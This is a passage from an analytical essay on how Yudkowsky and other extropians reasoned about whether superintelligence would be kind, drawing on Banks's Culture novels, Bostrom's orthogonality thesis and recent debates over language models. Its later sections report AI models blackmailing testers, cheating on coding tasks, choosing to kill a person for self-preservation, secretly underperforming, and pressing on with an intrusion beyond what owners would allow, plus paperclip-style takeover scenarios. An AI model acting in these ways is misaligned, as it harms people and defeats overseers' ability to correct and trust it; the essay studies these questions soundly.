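Yudkowsky had already included the Archive in *Singularity Analysis*, in a list of sixteen "Zone Barriers", or reasons why superintelligences might leave humans alone or have only limited dealings with them. He said the list covered ways, "both plausible and science-fictional", to have humans and superintelligences in the same world or novel. He rated how likely each barrier was and, for many of them, named a story that showed the result.

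| Zone Barrier | What would happen | Story he named | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Superintelligences leave our universe, and humanity is left alone | *Marooned in Realtime* | Moderate probability |
| The Mortal/Singularity Compact | Superintelligences give a tiny share of their computing capacity to the species that created them | *Permutation City* | Low probability |
| The Archive | People become superintelligent, but their old selves live on | A mixture of the Culture, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Permutation City* | Low probability |
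| Bottlenecks | AI gets stuck not far above the human level | John Barnes, *Mother of Storms* | Slightly plausible |
| Synchronization | Everybody's intelligence increases at the same pace | "The Gentle Seduction" | Very slightly plausible |
| The Pause | A few people with advanced nanotechnology stop everyone else's progress for a thousand years | *Aristoi* | Very slightly plausible |
| Zones of Thought | Physics keeps superintelligence at the edge of the galaxy | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Not plausible |

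The list shows that Yudkowsky doubted some of the futures in his favourite books. He thought the Zones would not happen "outside of science fiction", and he considered the Archive unlikely even though he preferred to live there. He also included futures that novelists had not covered. He gave a moderate probability to one in which superintelligences conclude that nothing has any value and stop doing anything.

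Yudkowsky's ratings are impressions, and he subtitled the essay "A Series of Educated Guesses". A familiar novel can make a guess seem better supported than it is, because readers remember the novel's whole world and forget that only a line or two of argument supports the guess. The Culture has no entry, and Yudkowsky mentioned it only as part of the Archive and as a possible example of Powers blocking one another's plans.

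### What they took for granted

Members were good at spotting devices that existed for the plot. Sandberg noted that Vinge made his superintelligences convincing mostly by keeping them offstage. Yudkowsky expected a rapidly self-improving AI in real life, but he told Finney that a gradual increase in human intelligence was "Great for _stories_", whereas an author writing about such an AI needs "a great big Zone" to have any humans in the book.

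They were less careful about whether the machines would be friendly. The clearest case is Sullivan's message about extropian principles, in which he criticised Banks's economics and noted the faster-than-light travel and the improbable number of humanoid species. He then described a smaller version of the Culture he found plausible, with ships and habitats around our own sun, "friendly AI, lots of automation, lots of power from solar panels". He treated friendly AI as one more technology on the list and did not explain how anyone would make an AI friendly.

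The idea of a civilised Singularity has the same gap. Sullivan saw that Banks assumed civilised people would stay civilised, but the argument also depends on the machines inheriting their makers' manners. George did not question that assumption either. He disliked the Minds, objecting that they were bossy and that socialism could not have produced them, but he still called the Culture as good a vision as anyone could hope for of machines that "look after us".

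These messages do not prove that the assumption came from Banks. People who hope for a good future might assume that machines will be friendly without reading any novels, and Yudkowsky had expected ethical Powers even though Vinge's Powers gave him little reason to. But the Culture novels made it easy to skip the question of whether machines would be friendly, because the Minds are already kind when the first book begins.

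Nine years later, Fehlinger thought the fashion had reversed. He complained that some "hard-core futurists" had begun to "pooh-pooh" all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post, quotes this complaint, and the blogger took him to mean Singularitarians such as Yudkowsky.

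## Would a superintelligence be kind without being made so?

Most of the extropians who hoped for kind machines gave no reason to expect them. Yudkowsky did have a reason, and he described it most fully in 2008, long after he had given it up, in a series of blog posts about his own mistakes. Pieced together from those posts, it has three premises:

- A more intelligent mind has truer beliefs about right and wrong.
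- True beliefs about right and wrong move any mind that holds them.
- What morality requires is good for humans.

If all of these are true, a sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind without anyone having to make it so. If any of them is false, the argument fails. A machine might be a superb engineer with no moral opinions. It might know that it ought to spare people but not be motivated to, as a swindler can know that fraud is wrong. Or it might be entirely moral and decide that the atoms in human bodies would do more good if used for something else.

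Late in his career, Banks claimed that intelligence brings empathy and so better behaviour, which depends on much the same premises. He stated this as a belief, whereas Yudkowsky tried to prove his version, so it is easier to see where Yudkowsky's argument fails.

### "Supermorality"

Yudkowsky traced the idea to his childhood in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a post now on the website Read the Sequences. When he questioned his parents' religion, they told him that logic has limits and that experience matters more. He concluded that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. When someone later objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this as another case of someone playing down intelligence. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking hard, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about whether to cooperate with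 a partner or betray them, to a chimpanzee. So it seemed obvious to him that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

His examples show that intelligence helps somebody who already wants to be good. A chimpanzee can't understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a person who understands it very well may use it to choose the best moment to betray someone.

He also needed a reason for the machine to act on what it knew. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the same site, he recalled thinking of "should" as "a kind of purely abstract essence of compellingness", so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He told readers of Overcoming Bias that the inherent rightness of right actions had seemed to him a fact like any other. Philosophers who wrote mysteriously about the redness of red had encouraged him to leave that rightness unexplained.

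Many philosophers think that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them, but they are generalising from humans, who grow up with sympathy, shame and a need for company. Such judgements might not motivate a mind that has none of these.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building the machine even if life turned out to be meaningless. If it is meaningless, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. The expected value of any action is then

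p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The last term is zero whatever anyone does, so it can't favour one action over another, and he thought he could ignore it. If life does have a meaning, humans had failed to agree on it in thousands of years and needed something cleverer to find it. He told people who warned that the machine would wipe out humanity that either they thought this would be the right thing to do, or they thought nothing was right and so had no grounds for objecting.

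The arithmetic is correct, but the argument omits the possibility that human lives matter enormously to humans and not at all to some other kind of mind. Building that mind would be a disaster that does not cancel out of the sum. Yudkowsky missed this because he assumed that whatever compels any mind whatsoever is what people mean by "right". He wrote in 2008 that he had not even thought to state this assumption.

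### Spare atoms

The first premise Yudkowsky gave up was that Powers would only destroy people who threatened them. In "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", his message of September 1998, he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He now accepted that "simple efficiency may require it".

He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of the dark outcomes were anywhere from 0% to 90%. He argued that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it was so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater".

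Yudkowsky still believed that superintelligences always do what is right, so if they killed everyone, killing everyone would be right. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he confirmed that by 1999 he had accepted this bleak conclusion. For all he knew, morality might require human extinction, and if it did, he saw no virtue in resisting.

At this stage he worried that a machine's perfect values might have no place for people, not that its values might be bad. An engineer who believes this has nothing to fix, because making the machine favour humans would make it less moral.

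### A plan for the other case

Yudkowsky gave up the rest of the argument more slowly. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Tiny Note of Discord*, part of a project in which LessWrong readers revisited his posts, he began to see his mistake when he noticed a tiny inconsistency. It concerned the case he had cancelled out of his calculation, in which life had no built-in meaning. His theory implied that respecting people's wishes would then be no better than ignoring them, yet he still cared what the machine would do to people.

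So he made a contingency plan in case the machine found no morality to obey. That plan, Friendly AI, became his life's work. The companion summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, explains that with the plan in place he could doubt his moral theory without concluding that all was lost, and he gradually moved towards better ideas.

By 2001, Yudkowsky saw benevolence as something that engineers must build into an AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published that year, was his first full account of this view. It described the design features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and analysed how AI psychology was likely to differ from human psychology.

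In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described another shock, which came late in 2002. He realised that he could do everything he was supposed to do and nature could still kill him. After six years of failing to update his plans, he decided he must stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build such a machine.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He thought making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in arriving sooner unless the result was good. Yudkowsky answered that the two tasks were inseparable: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

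Yudkowsky and Legg both had a point. If Yudkowsky was right, a team can't build a powerful mind first and add kindness at the end. But Legg's warning about speed applied either way, because a careful team can't protect anyone if another team finishes first.

### The blank mind

Yudkowsky once imagined handing the whole problem to a superintelligence that started with no values. He later called this imagined mind a "ghost of perfect emptiness". He expected it to see that it knew nothing about morality, decide to investigate, and get the right answer because it was so clever.

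In *Could Anything Be Right?* Yudkowsky explained why this can't work. To investigate anything, a machine has to run a procedure and have a way to interpret the output. If it has no idea what morality is, it has no reason to choose careful philosophy over a Ouija board. It could look for a better procedure, but it would need another procedure to do that, so at some point its builders have to supply one. A commenter on Overcoming Bias who had also held Yudkowsky's old view argued that nobody can program a search without specifying what would count as finding the thing.

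Yudkowsky also imagined a morality that no human could perceive and that no argument could ever make appealing to any of us. He asked what would make it morality, rather than a stone tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it. He concluded that when people talk about right and wrong, they mean something their own minds already partly recognise. A machine that lacks this recognition may decide what to do by some other standard.

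One reader replied that human intuitions are as arbitrary as the tablet, since they are only what evolution happened to produce. This is a serious objection to treating human morality as the truth, but it doesn't support the expectation that the blank machine will be kind. If human values are an accident of evolution, there is even less reason to expect a machine to arrive at them on its own.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky expected the text to be out of date by late June, then added that this had taken two days.

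### Would Vinge's novel have warned him?

A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline of AI risk wondered whether Yudkowsky would have thought of Friendly AI several years sooner if he had first encountered the Singularity in *A Fire Upon the Deep* rather than *True Names*. It is hard to finish *A Fire Upon the Deep* believing that intelligent minds are always good.

The dates count against the idea that the Blight in *A Fire Upon the Deep* changed Yudkowsky's mind. He was already discussing the novel's Powers with Finney in September 1998, so he knew about the Blight and still believed in supermorality. A reader who thinks that real superintelligences are moral can treat the Blight as a villain the plot required. If the novel did influence him, it may have been through its other Powers, which ignore people much as people ignore insects. His fear that a superintelligence would use people's atoms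 for something else is closer to their indifference than to the Blight.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky wrote that "science fiction exalting the siblinghood of sentience" was not the ultimate flaw behind his mistaken belief that a superintelligence would be kind without being made so. He thought a higher standard of rigour would have saved him whatever he had read. He had been good at refuting other people's arguments but had never attacked his own in the same way.

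### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named the objection the "orthogonality thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, engineers can make a chess program better at winning without making it care about its opponent's feelings.

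The standard illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything it can reach into them, including people, without hating anyone. Bostrom pointed out that machines with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so a superintelligence that is merely indifferent to people may still kill everyone.

In Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", which Carlsmith retells in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, humans meet an intelligent alien species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. The aliens have thought about the practice at length and could have changed it, but they consider it the heart of morality. The story shows that a person can imagine such a species without contradiction, which is nearly all that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims, but it doesn't show that such a species is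 likely.

The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people sometimes suppose. It is only the claim that a brilliant and heartless mind is possible, not an estimate of how often builders would produce one. A kind superintelligence is just as possible. Anyone arguing that the danger is real must also show that builders are likely to fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

Yudkowsky argued in "Value Is Fragile", a January 2009 post, that a superintelligence would not be kind by default, because human values are complicated and leaving out one part can ruin the rest. His best example is boredom. A machine might learn nearly everything people care about, including happiness and consciousness, but not their dislike of repetition. It might then find the single best experience anyone could have and repeat it indefinitely, because by its own standards nothing would be missing.

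The example is persuasive about boredom, but it does not generalise to every human value. A future without humour would be poorer but still worth having. How much harm a missing value does depends on which value it is and how hard the machine pursues the values it has. The argument is strongest for a machine that pursues one fixed goal to the limit and that nobody can correct.

Banks had also relied on boredom when he argued that no self-respecting AI would fill the universe with copies of itself. If Yudkowsky is right, builders must remember to give an AI the capacity for boredom, along with everything else that matters. Because Banks's stories begin long after somebody has done so, the Minds show what he hoped for but not that a first attempt would succeed.

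### What moral realists reply

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists expect every good enough reasoner to reach these truths, as mathematicians on any planet would presumably agree about prime numbers. If so, a superintelligence should be better than we are at ethics, as it would be at everything else.

The comparison with mathematics is also a problem for the realist, because knowing which numbers are prime does not make anyone want to do anything. Moral truths would have to be different, so that understanding them is enough to make a mind care. Bostrom argued that even if a fully rational being must care, a machine could be extremely good at planning and prediction without being fully rational in that sense, and it would be no less dangerous.

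In the Overcoming Bias discussion, Phil Goetz argued that human morality may have evolved in a good direction without anyone understanding how, just as species become fitter without having a theory of fitness. He thought a machine that served people's current wishes, or some improved version of them, would remove the forces that had guided morality and make its present flaws permanent. Yudkowsky accused him of "still pursuing a mysterious essence of rightness". Goetz said he had now made his point twice without being understood.

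Goetz's worry deserves a better answer than it got. People in most earlier centuries would have asked a machine to preserve things that now seem monstrous, and we probably still have things to learn too. Another commenter feared that most people might turn out to want "puppies, sex, and crack". Goetz wanted designers to understand morality first and build a system around it, which would be even harder than Friendly AI. He did not claim that any superintelligence would find the right path unaided.

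### Machines that learned from us

The newer reply, which does not depend on moral truth, is that a machine might pick up human values from its training, along with grammar. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote most of their arguments before large language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. Companies then train these models further to be helpful.

Iceman, who wrote *Friendship Is Optimal*, came to think that a superintelligence would be kind without being made so. In his retraction, he argued that language models work "nothing like" CelestAI, the story's AI, because they learn human values from text and nobody gives them an explicit goal to maximise. In *Varieties of Doom*, a long essay on the ways AI might go wrong, John David Pressman (2025) reports the retraction and calls it premature, but shares much of the reasoning behind it.

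Others who once expected alien minds have changed their views in the same direction. Marginal Revolution's *Roko on AI risk* (2025) reprints a post by Roko, an early member of Yudkowsky's movement, who now thinks the movement was wrong about all its core claims. He agrees that the range of possible minds is vast, but argues that engineers did not pick one at random. They built models of human language because human data was plentiful, and the result is "not that alien". *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* describes looking for emotions that only these models or only humans have, and noticing almost none.

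Some critics think the earlier fears came from stories. *Noosphere89's Shortform* blamed fan fiction such as *Friendship Is Optimal* for much of the pessimism on LessWrong. Another member replied that this seemed "pretty clearly false", and a third, who does expect disaster, said he had deliberately not read the best-known example. The orthogonality thesis has to be judged on its own merits, whatever drew people to the subject.

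Pressman begins his case by arguing that language models understand ordinary requests long before they are superintelligent. He is objecting to Bostrom's 2014 book. *Superintelligence* described an AI that understands its programmers did not mean what they literally asked for, but carries out the literal request anyway because that is its goal. Readers of Pressman's essay disputed whether Bostrom had ever denied that AI could understand requests this early. Either way, if a model grasps what "be kind" means while it is still weak, its builders can use that understanding to train it instead of writing out all of human morality by hand.

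He also thinks that separately trained models above a certain size come to represent the world in similar ways. Researchers can translate between two models' internal representations without matched examples. Yudkowsky's earlier suggestion that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia now looks wrong for the systems people actually build.

Pressman cautions that models that agree about what the world is like can still have different goals. A text predictor can be kind because of the text it learned from, but he expects future systems to combine it with a planner that searches for ways to reach a goal, and the planner has no kindness of its own. An intensive enough search can make an otherwise kind model do something awful.

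He then asks whether AIs that replaced humanity would be worth having, and estimates the chance that they would have each of several qualities:

| Quality | His estimate |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There are many of them, not one | 90% |
| They care about one another, if they want to have fun | 99% |
| They get bored | 90% |
| They don't simply tamper with their own reward signal | 80% |
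| They keep learning | 90% |

Multiplying these gives about 46%, which he lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. He puts the chance of something like the paperclip machine at well under 1%.

Pressman expects boredom because any working agent needs something to stop it from repeating itself. A model that predicts the next word from the previous ones can get stuck in a loop, since each repetition makes another more likely. He thinks human boredom may be much the same mechanism as whatever breaks that loop. If he is right, builders would have to include at least one of the values Yudkowsky feared they might forget, because the machine would not work without it. But a program can avoid repeating words and still fill a galaxy with slightly different paperclips.

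The same figures can also support the pessimists. A 46% chance of getting everything on the list leaves a 54% chance of missing something, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether one gap would spoil the future. Pressman's figure for the worst case is tiny because it is the chance that everything fails at once. He also assumes the qualities are independent, though a single mistake in training could remove several. He warns readers not to take the numbers literally.

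None of his questions is about whether the AIs would be kind to us. The AIs could be conscious, playful and fond of one another on an Earth without people. Pressman would consider that outcome an atrocity, though much better than AIs that turn everything into paperclips. Yudkowsky was prepared to accept something close to it in 1998.

One reader of Pressman's essay thought that a superintelligence might see humans as relatives, because human minds also combine simpler parts into a larger whole. He compared this to the Flenser in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a member of a species in which each individual is a pack of dog-like animals thinking together. The example weakens his argument, because the Flenser takes other packs apart and recombines them in cruel experiments. The reader admitted that humans are not reliably nice to one another either.

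### Does human-like mean safe?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the strongest empirical case against the idea that machine minds are alien. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their paper responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce minds with strange goals. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of models behaving badly, including one that blackmailed people in a test, one that cheated on coding tasks and one that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is "distinctly human, not alien".

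Barnett and colleagues also argue that builders can correct problems as they arise. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far more compliant because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once a machine is strong enough to defeat humanity, since nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are more like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world.

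In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that human text is enough to produce human values. People got their values from living, mating and cooperating in small groups of hunter-gatherers, they argue, whereas AIs imitate writing and solve artificial problems. They doubt that even evolution would produce the same values if it started again from jellyfish. But a language model doesn't have to repeat human evolution if it can copy some of what evolution produced. It is an open question whether a model trained on human writing learns only to describe caring or also learns to care.

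A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues questioned whether any of this should reassure anyone. He wrote that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because that person would have preferences other people don't share. On that view, an AI could do harm through ordinary selfishness, even without alien values. In *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, a critic of the most extreme forecasts also thinks some risk remains. But he thinks everyone should be less afraid, because many of those forecasts came from a time when people could hardly conceive of an advanced AI that was not a paperclip maximiser.

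Yudkowsky and Soares's list also included several models that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that the AI company Anthropic invented. Barnett and colleagues point out that such harmful behaviour is rare. None of these cases can show whether a mind would become kind unaided, since companies train their models to be helpful and friendly.

Understanding people's wishes is also different from respecting them. Suppose testers ask a capable model to break into a simulated computer system but accidentally connect it to a real one. The model might notice signs that the system is real and be able to explain exactly why the owners would object, but still carry on.

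Such a model's only fault would be that it put too much weight on finishing the job. This is a common human fault rather than an alien one, but that would do little to reassure the model's owners.

Even a model that acted on its moral beliefs, as Yudkowsky once expected, could cause trouble. If it came to think that some of its work was morally wrong, it might refuse openly or secretly do the work badly on purpose.

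Its scruples might be reasonable, but its builders would not have chosen them and might not find out about them.

The case also complicates the argument that each new version is safer than the last. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap, and in Astra the gap grew during training. OpenAI found the problem, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but only after training a more capable model that had it.

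## Would people live well under benevolent Minds?

In December 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether, if somebody managed the hardest part and built Minds that would always care about people, the result would be worth having. By then he no longer expected a superintelligence to be kind by default, but he thought even a kind one could spoil human life just by being nearby and better at everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this question in a series of posts on what he called fun theory, about what would make a future worth living in. His January 2009 summary for novelists and futurists, *31 Laws of Fun*, advised them to imagine a typical day for someone who has been getting used to utopia for a while. He explained that a tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but might be having less fun two months later.

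### "Amputation of Destiny"

Yudkowsky picked the Culture because it always comes up when people discuss utopias in science fiction. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he called Iain Banks "the one to beat".

Yudkowsky's first complaints are about daily life. People in the Culture play very complicated games, but the results rarely change the rest of their lives, and they have little reason to be curious about a future that will be much like the present. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it rather than telling them to work it out for themselves, so they gain little by becoming more capable. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that they should grow into Minds over time, but they seem to get no cleverer with age, and after about four hundred years they choose to die. He suspected that these facts were connected, presumably because a person who has stopped growing eventually runs out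 of reasons to live.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was about the Minds themselves, and he explained it through C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children enter Narnia and help overthrow a witch who has imposed an endless winter, but it is Aslan, a godlike talking lion, who gathers the army and defeats her. Yudkowsky thought the children were "just along for the ride", and that the plot would make more sense without the lion. Similarly, a Mind could have done better at anything a human does in the Culture.

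This is a little unfair to Lewis. Peter, the eldest boy, leads the army while Aslan is away, and they would have lost if his brother Edmund hadn't broken the witch's wand. People can do things that matter in a world with an Aslan, provided he is sometimes absent.

Yudkowsky said his objection to the Minds was separate from their habit of using people as pawns. He expected readers to reply that this habit was the real trouble and that a better society would forbid it. He asked them to imagine the same technology, wealth, freedom and length of life, but with no Minds "to usurp the role of main character". Anyone who would prefer that world has to count the Minds as a drawback, even if the benefits outweigh it.

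He objected to having greater beings on the same playing field as people, because the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He did not mind such beings existing elsewhere, and believed that reality is large enough to contain vast numbers of them already. He saw two ways to avoid the problem. Either the superintelligences stay out of human affairs, or whoever creates new human-level people gives them different emotions, so that they don't feel overshadowed.

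Robin Hanson complained in the comments that this was only a list of Yudkowsky's own tastes, which probably differ from most people's, and asked for arguments. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to argue about what is worth wanting for its own sake, except by describing a situation and seeing what people prefer. The commenters' preferences were mixed. One definitely wanted superintelligences nearby, for the diversity, and did not care about losing the leading role because he had never expected to have it.

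That commenter had a point, since hardly anyone is the main character of history now. But most people today are needed by somebody, if only a child or an employer, so Yudkowsky's worry about no longer being needed applies to them too.

### A superintelligence that is not a person

Yudkowsky's alternative was to build a superintelligence that is not a person. He came to this idea through a different problem. An AI that manages human affairs has to predict what people will do, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, a summary of one of his earlier posts, describes the danger as conscious minds "trapped helplessly inside" the machine. To prevent this, he wanted a test that could identify some computations as definitely not people. He admitted he was somewhat confused about the subject, but thought it would probably be easier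 to build the superintelligence itself without conscious experience.

Yudkowsky also had a moral reason not to create a conscious superintelligence. In *Can't Unbirth a Child*, he advised anyone with too much power to do only what they must and to avoid what they can't undo. Engineers could make an unconscious machine conscious later, but they could not take back a new person. Meanwhile, humans could become more intelligent at whatever pace gave them good lives, then decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create and whether to put Minds in it. Yudkowsky thought creating a conscious superintelligence on his own authority might "amputate someone else's destiny", and he did not want to make that choice for the six billion people then alive.

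The proposed machine would not be conscious, but it could still outdo people, just as a chess program can beat a player as badly as a grandmaster can. If people stop working things out because a Mind will always tell them the answer, they will probably also stop when an unconscious machine tells them, unless its designers make it hold back. The proposal deals better with rank, because a machine without experiences cannot look down on anyone and has no interests of its own to set against ours. But it cannot enjoy anyone's company either, and one commenter feared such a machine more than a conscious one because he thought it more likely to make mistakes.

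### Objections about power

Another commenter on the essay argued that people in search of glory have ruined one civilisation after another, and that the Culture needs Minds to protect it from "usurpers and barbarians". This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, who assumes in his thought experiment that everything else about the Culture, including its peace, would survive the Minds' removal. Under his own plan, though, the unconscious superintelligence could restrain such people.

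Letting people become more intelligent makes the problem harder. A commenter called Zubon pointed out that, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. That person could then make everyone else's efforts pointless, just as a manufactured Mind would. Zubon also thought it odd to forbid one person from becoming smarter because the others were not ready.

Yudkowsky suggested that the superintelligence could separate people who grew too fast from everyone else, or run different people's minds at different speeds. If a woman gains ability ten times as fast as her neighbours by her own clock, running her mind at a tenth of their speed would let them all gain the same amount each calendar year, but she would experience only a tenth as much time as they do. Later commenters thought people would care a lot about how fast they ran, and that those running at different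 speeds would drift apart. One preferred creating huge numbers of new people with little interest in status, so that everybody already alive could feel exceptional. These new people would exist for somebody else's benefit, like the companions CelestAI makes for its ponies.

Each of Yudkowsky's solutions needs an enforcer stronger than the smartest person. His future, like Banks's, would therefore have a guardian that nobody could overrule, but unlike Banks's Minds, this guardian would not be a person.

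Many critics have taken up Banks's own remark that the humans on a ship are partly pets. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a blog post that deliberately reads the books against their obvious meaning, starts from how alike the citizens are. Gurgeh is considered odd because he is competitive and not much interested in other people, yet he shares nearly all the Culture's values, and Earth is full of people like him. The Culture seems to have no sociopaths, and has to recruit an outsider when it wants one. Nobody raises an army of clones, although anybody could. The post concludes that the Minds must be shaping the population, perhaps by propaganda but more likely by changing its genes. It also calls Special Circumstances a sham, because the Minds could build artificial agents better than any of its humans. On this reading, people get "treats and attention" but no real influence.

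A reader objected that the Culture is more varied than this, citing a centuries-long dispute in *Look to Windward* between two groups over a giant cable-car network. The example shows that people in the Culture can disagree, but a Mind could let this dispute continue forever without risking anything.

The point about children is harder to answer. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joseph Heath made a similar argument, that any group with large families will eventually outnumber the rest, as the Amish might. The commenter concluded that the Culture will not last unless the Minds prevent this. Another commenter replied that such a group takes over only if its children keep their parents' ways, and that children growing up in the Culture might well not keep them.

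In a 2009 essay in The New Atlantis, the literary critic Alan Jacobs cited more direct evidence of control, which is that the Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality is changing because he speaks the Azadians' language almost all the time. He starts to play the game in the Culture's style only after speaking Marain again for a while. Banks told Roberts that Marain was supposed to be free of cultural bias but also to encourage clear, rational and even humane thought, and conceded that it was therefore "not really culturally neutral at all".

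Jacobs also noticed that outsiders often surprise the Minds, who misjudged the Chelgrians and seem to know from the start that they have not understood the politics of Azad. He inferred that the Minds are good at managing people who speak their language and use their drugs, and much worse at managing anyone else. If so, the peace within the Culture comes partly from training. A more innocent explanation is that contented people are easier to predict than people in the middle of a civil war. Jacobs even doubted that the Minds are always kind, because at the end of *Look to Windward* a Culture assassin kills a Chelgrian with great cruelty when nobody is there to be deterred.

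Banks told Roberts that technology in the Culture is "absolutely at the command of the humans", and added that drones and Minds command it too. By technology he meant machines that can't think or feel. His answer therefore means that people can give orders to a factory, but leaves open whether they can give orders to a Mind.

People would be more than pets if the Minds had some use for them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the Minds would, for the same reason that countries trade. Even if one country is better at making everything, both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. But trade protects the weaker partner only as long as the stronger one can't replace it with something better, as another commenter illustrated with numbers. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If the Mind divides its time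 equally and the human makes a widget, together they produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the matter in the human went towards a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets.

Banks did make a few humans useful to the Minds. *Consider Phlebas* mentions a tiny number who repeatedly reach the right decision, and the Minds respect them for it. Everyone else depends on the Minds liking them, as pets depend on their owners, although unlike pets they can argue, vote, or leave for another civilisation.

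### Objections that depend on what Banks left open

Several of these complaints depend on facts about the Culture that Banks never settled, or changed as he went along. The most important is whether its people could become Minds if they wanted to. Yudkowsky's complaint is about their taste if they could but don't bother, and about their freedom if the Minds would refuse. Some of his commenters assumed that anyone could become a Mind by asking, and wondered why nobody did.

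One commenter replied that most civilisations at the Culture's level choose to Sublime. The Culture is an exception, but anyone who wants more than it offers can leave, so the people who stay are the ones who like being human. This would explain their lack of ambition, and perhaps some of the sameness that the dystopia essay attributes to the Minds.

Yudkowsky called Subliming "an obvious later graft" and refused to treat *Excession* as part of the story. He asked why, if becoming more intelligent was so easy, neither the Culture nor the Idirans had done it to win their war. A commenter replied that the Sublimed lose interest in this universe, so Subliming would not help either side win. Another said that the Dra'Azon, the immensely powerful beings in *Consider Phlebas* who guard the planet where the lost Mind hides, were Sublimed in all but name. Yudkowsky, who had just reread the book,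 answered that it presents them only as a much older species. Nothing in the book suggests that anyone could become far more intelligent but chooses not to.

He is probably right about how Banks's ideas developed, but the later books are still relevant to what the Culture's people can do. Subliming isn't much like growing up, though. It usually happens to a whole civilisation at once, and those who go leave this world behind, whereas Yudkowsky wanted people to become greater and stay.

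The dystopia essay has a related weakness. Its author refuses to explain anything by what the story needed, so whatever Banks left out starts to look like something the Minds are hiding. There may be no clone armies because the Minds forbid them, or because Banks didn't want to write about one. The author also deleted a detail about a ship in *Excession* after a reader asked about it and he realised that the AI he had used to remind himself of the plot had made it up.

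### Objections about meaning

Banks himself raised the objection that humans' lives in the Culture lack a point, and giving them more power would not remove it. According to *Consider Phlebas*, the only desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless", and Contact's good works were the "sole justification" for the easy lives of the Culture's citizens.

Yudkowsky thought this was an unstable position. If people's lives in the Culture are good, they need no further justification, and if not, somebody should change them. Rescuing others can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be nobody left to rescue. The Minds could also do this work better and faster, so it can hardly justify the humans' existence. He dismissed the humans' jobs in Contact as "cute little roles".

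He presented too strict a choice, because someone can have a good life and still want to be useful to others. But he was right that the person doing the work has to be needed. A volunteer who learned that the charity had invented her job to cheer her up would feel worse than before.

In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath observes that societies have always needed customs that helped them survive. A society under constant threat admires soldiers, and one with factories admires punctuality. When machines meet every practical need, customs no longer have to be useful, and the ones that spread best win, as a chain letter does. The Culture spreads partly because drugs, sex and endless parties appeal to nearly everyone, and partly through Contact, which remakes other societies in the Culture's image.

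According to Heath, Contact is so energetic because its members have nothing else that matters. He argues that a hobby can't give meaning to a life, because anyone could drop it and "it would make no difference". Converting other civilisations gives people a purpose, so the Culture pushes harder to do it when their lives are emptier. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, and says that Banks tricks readers into sympathising with them.

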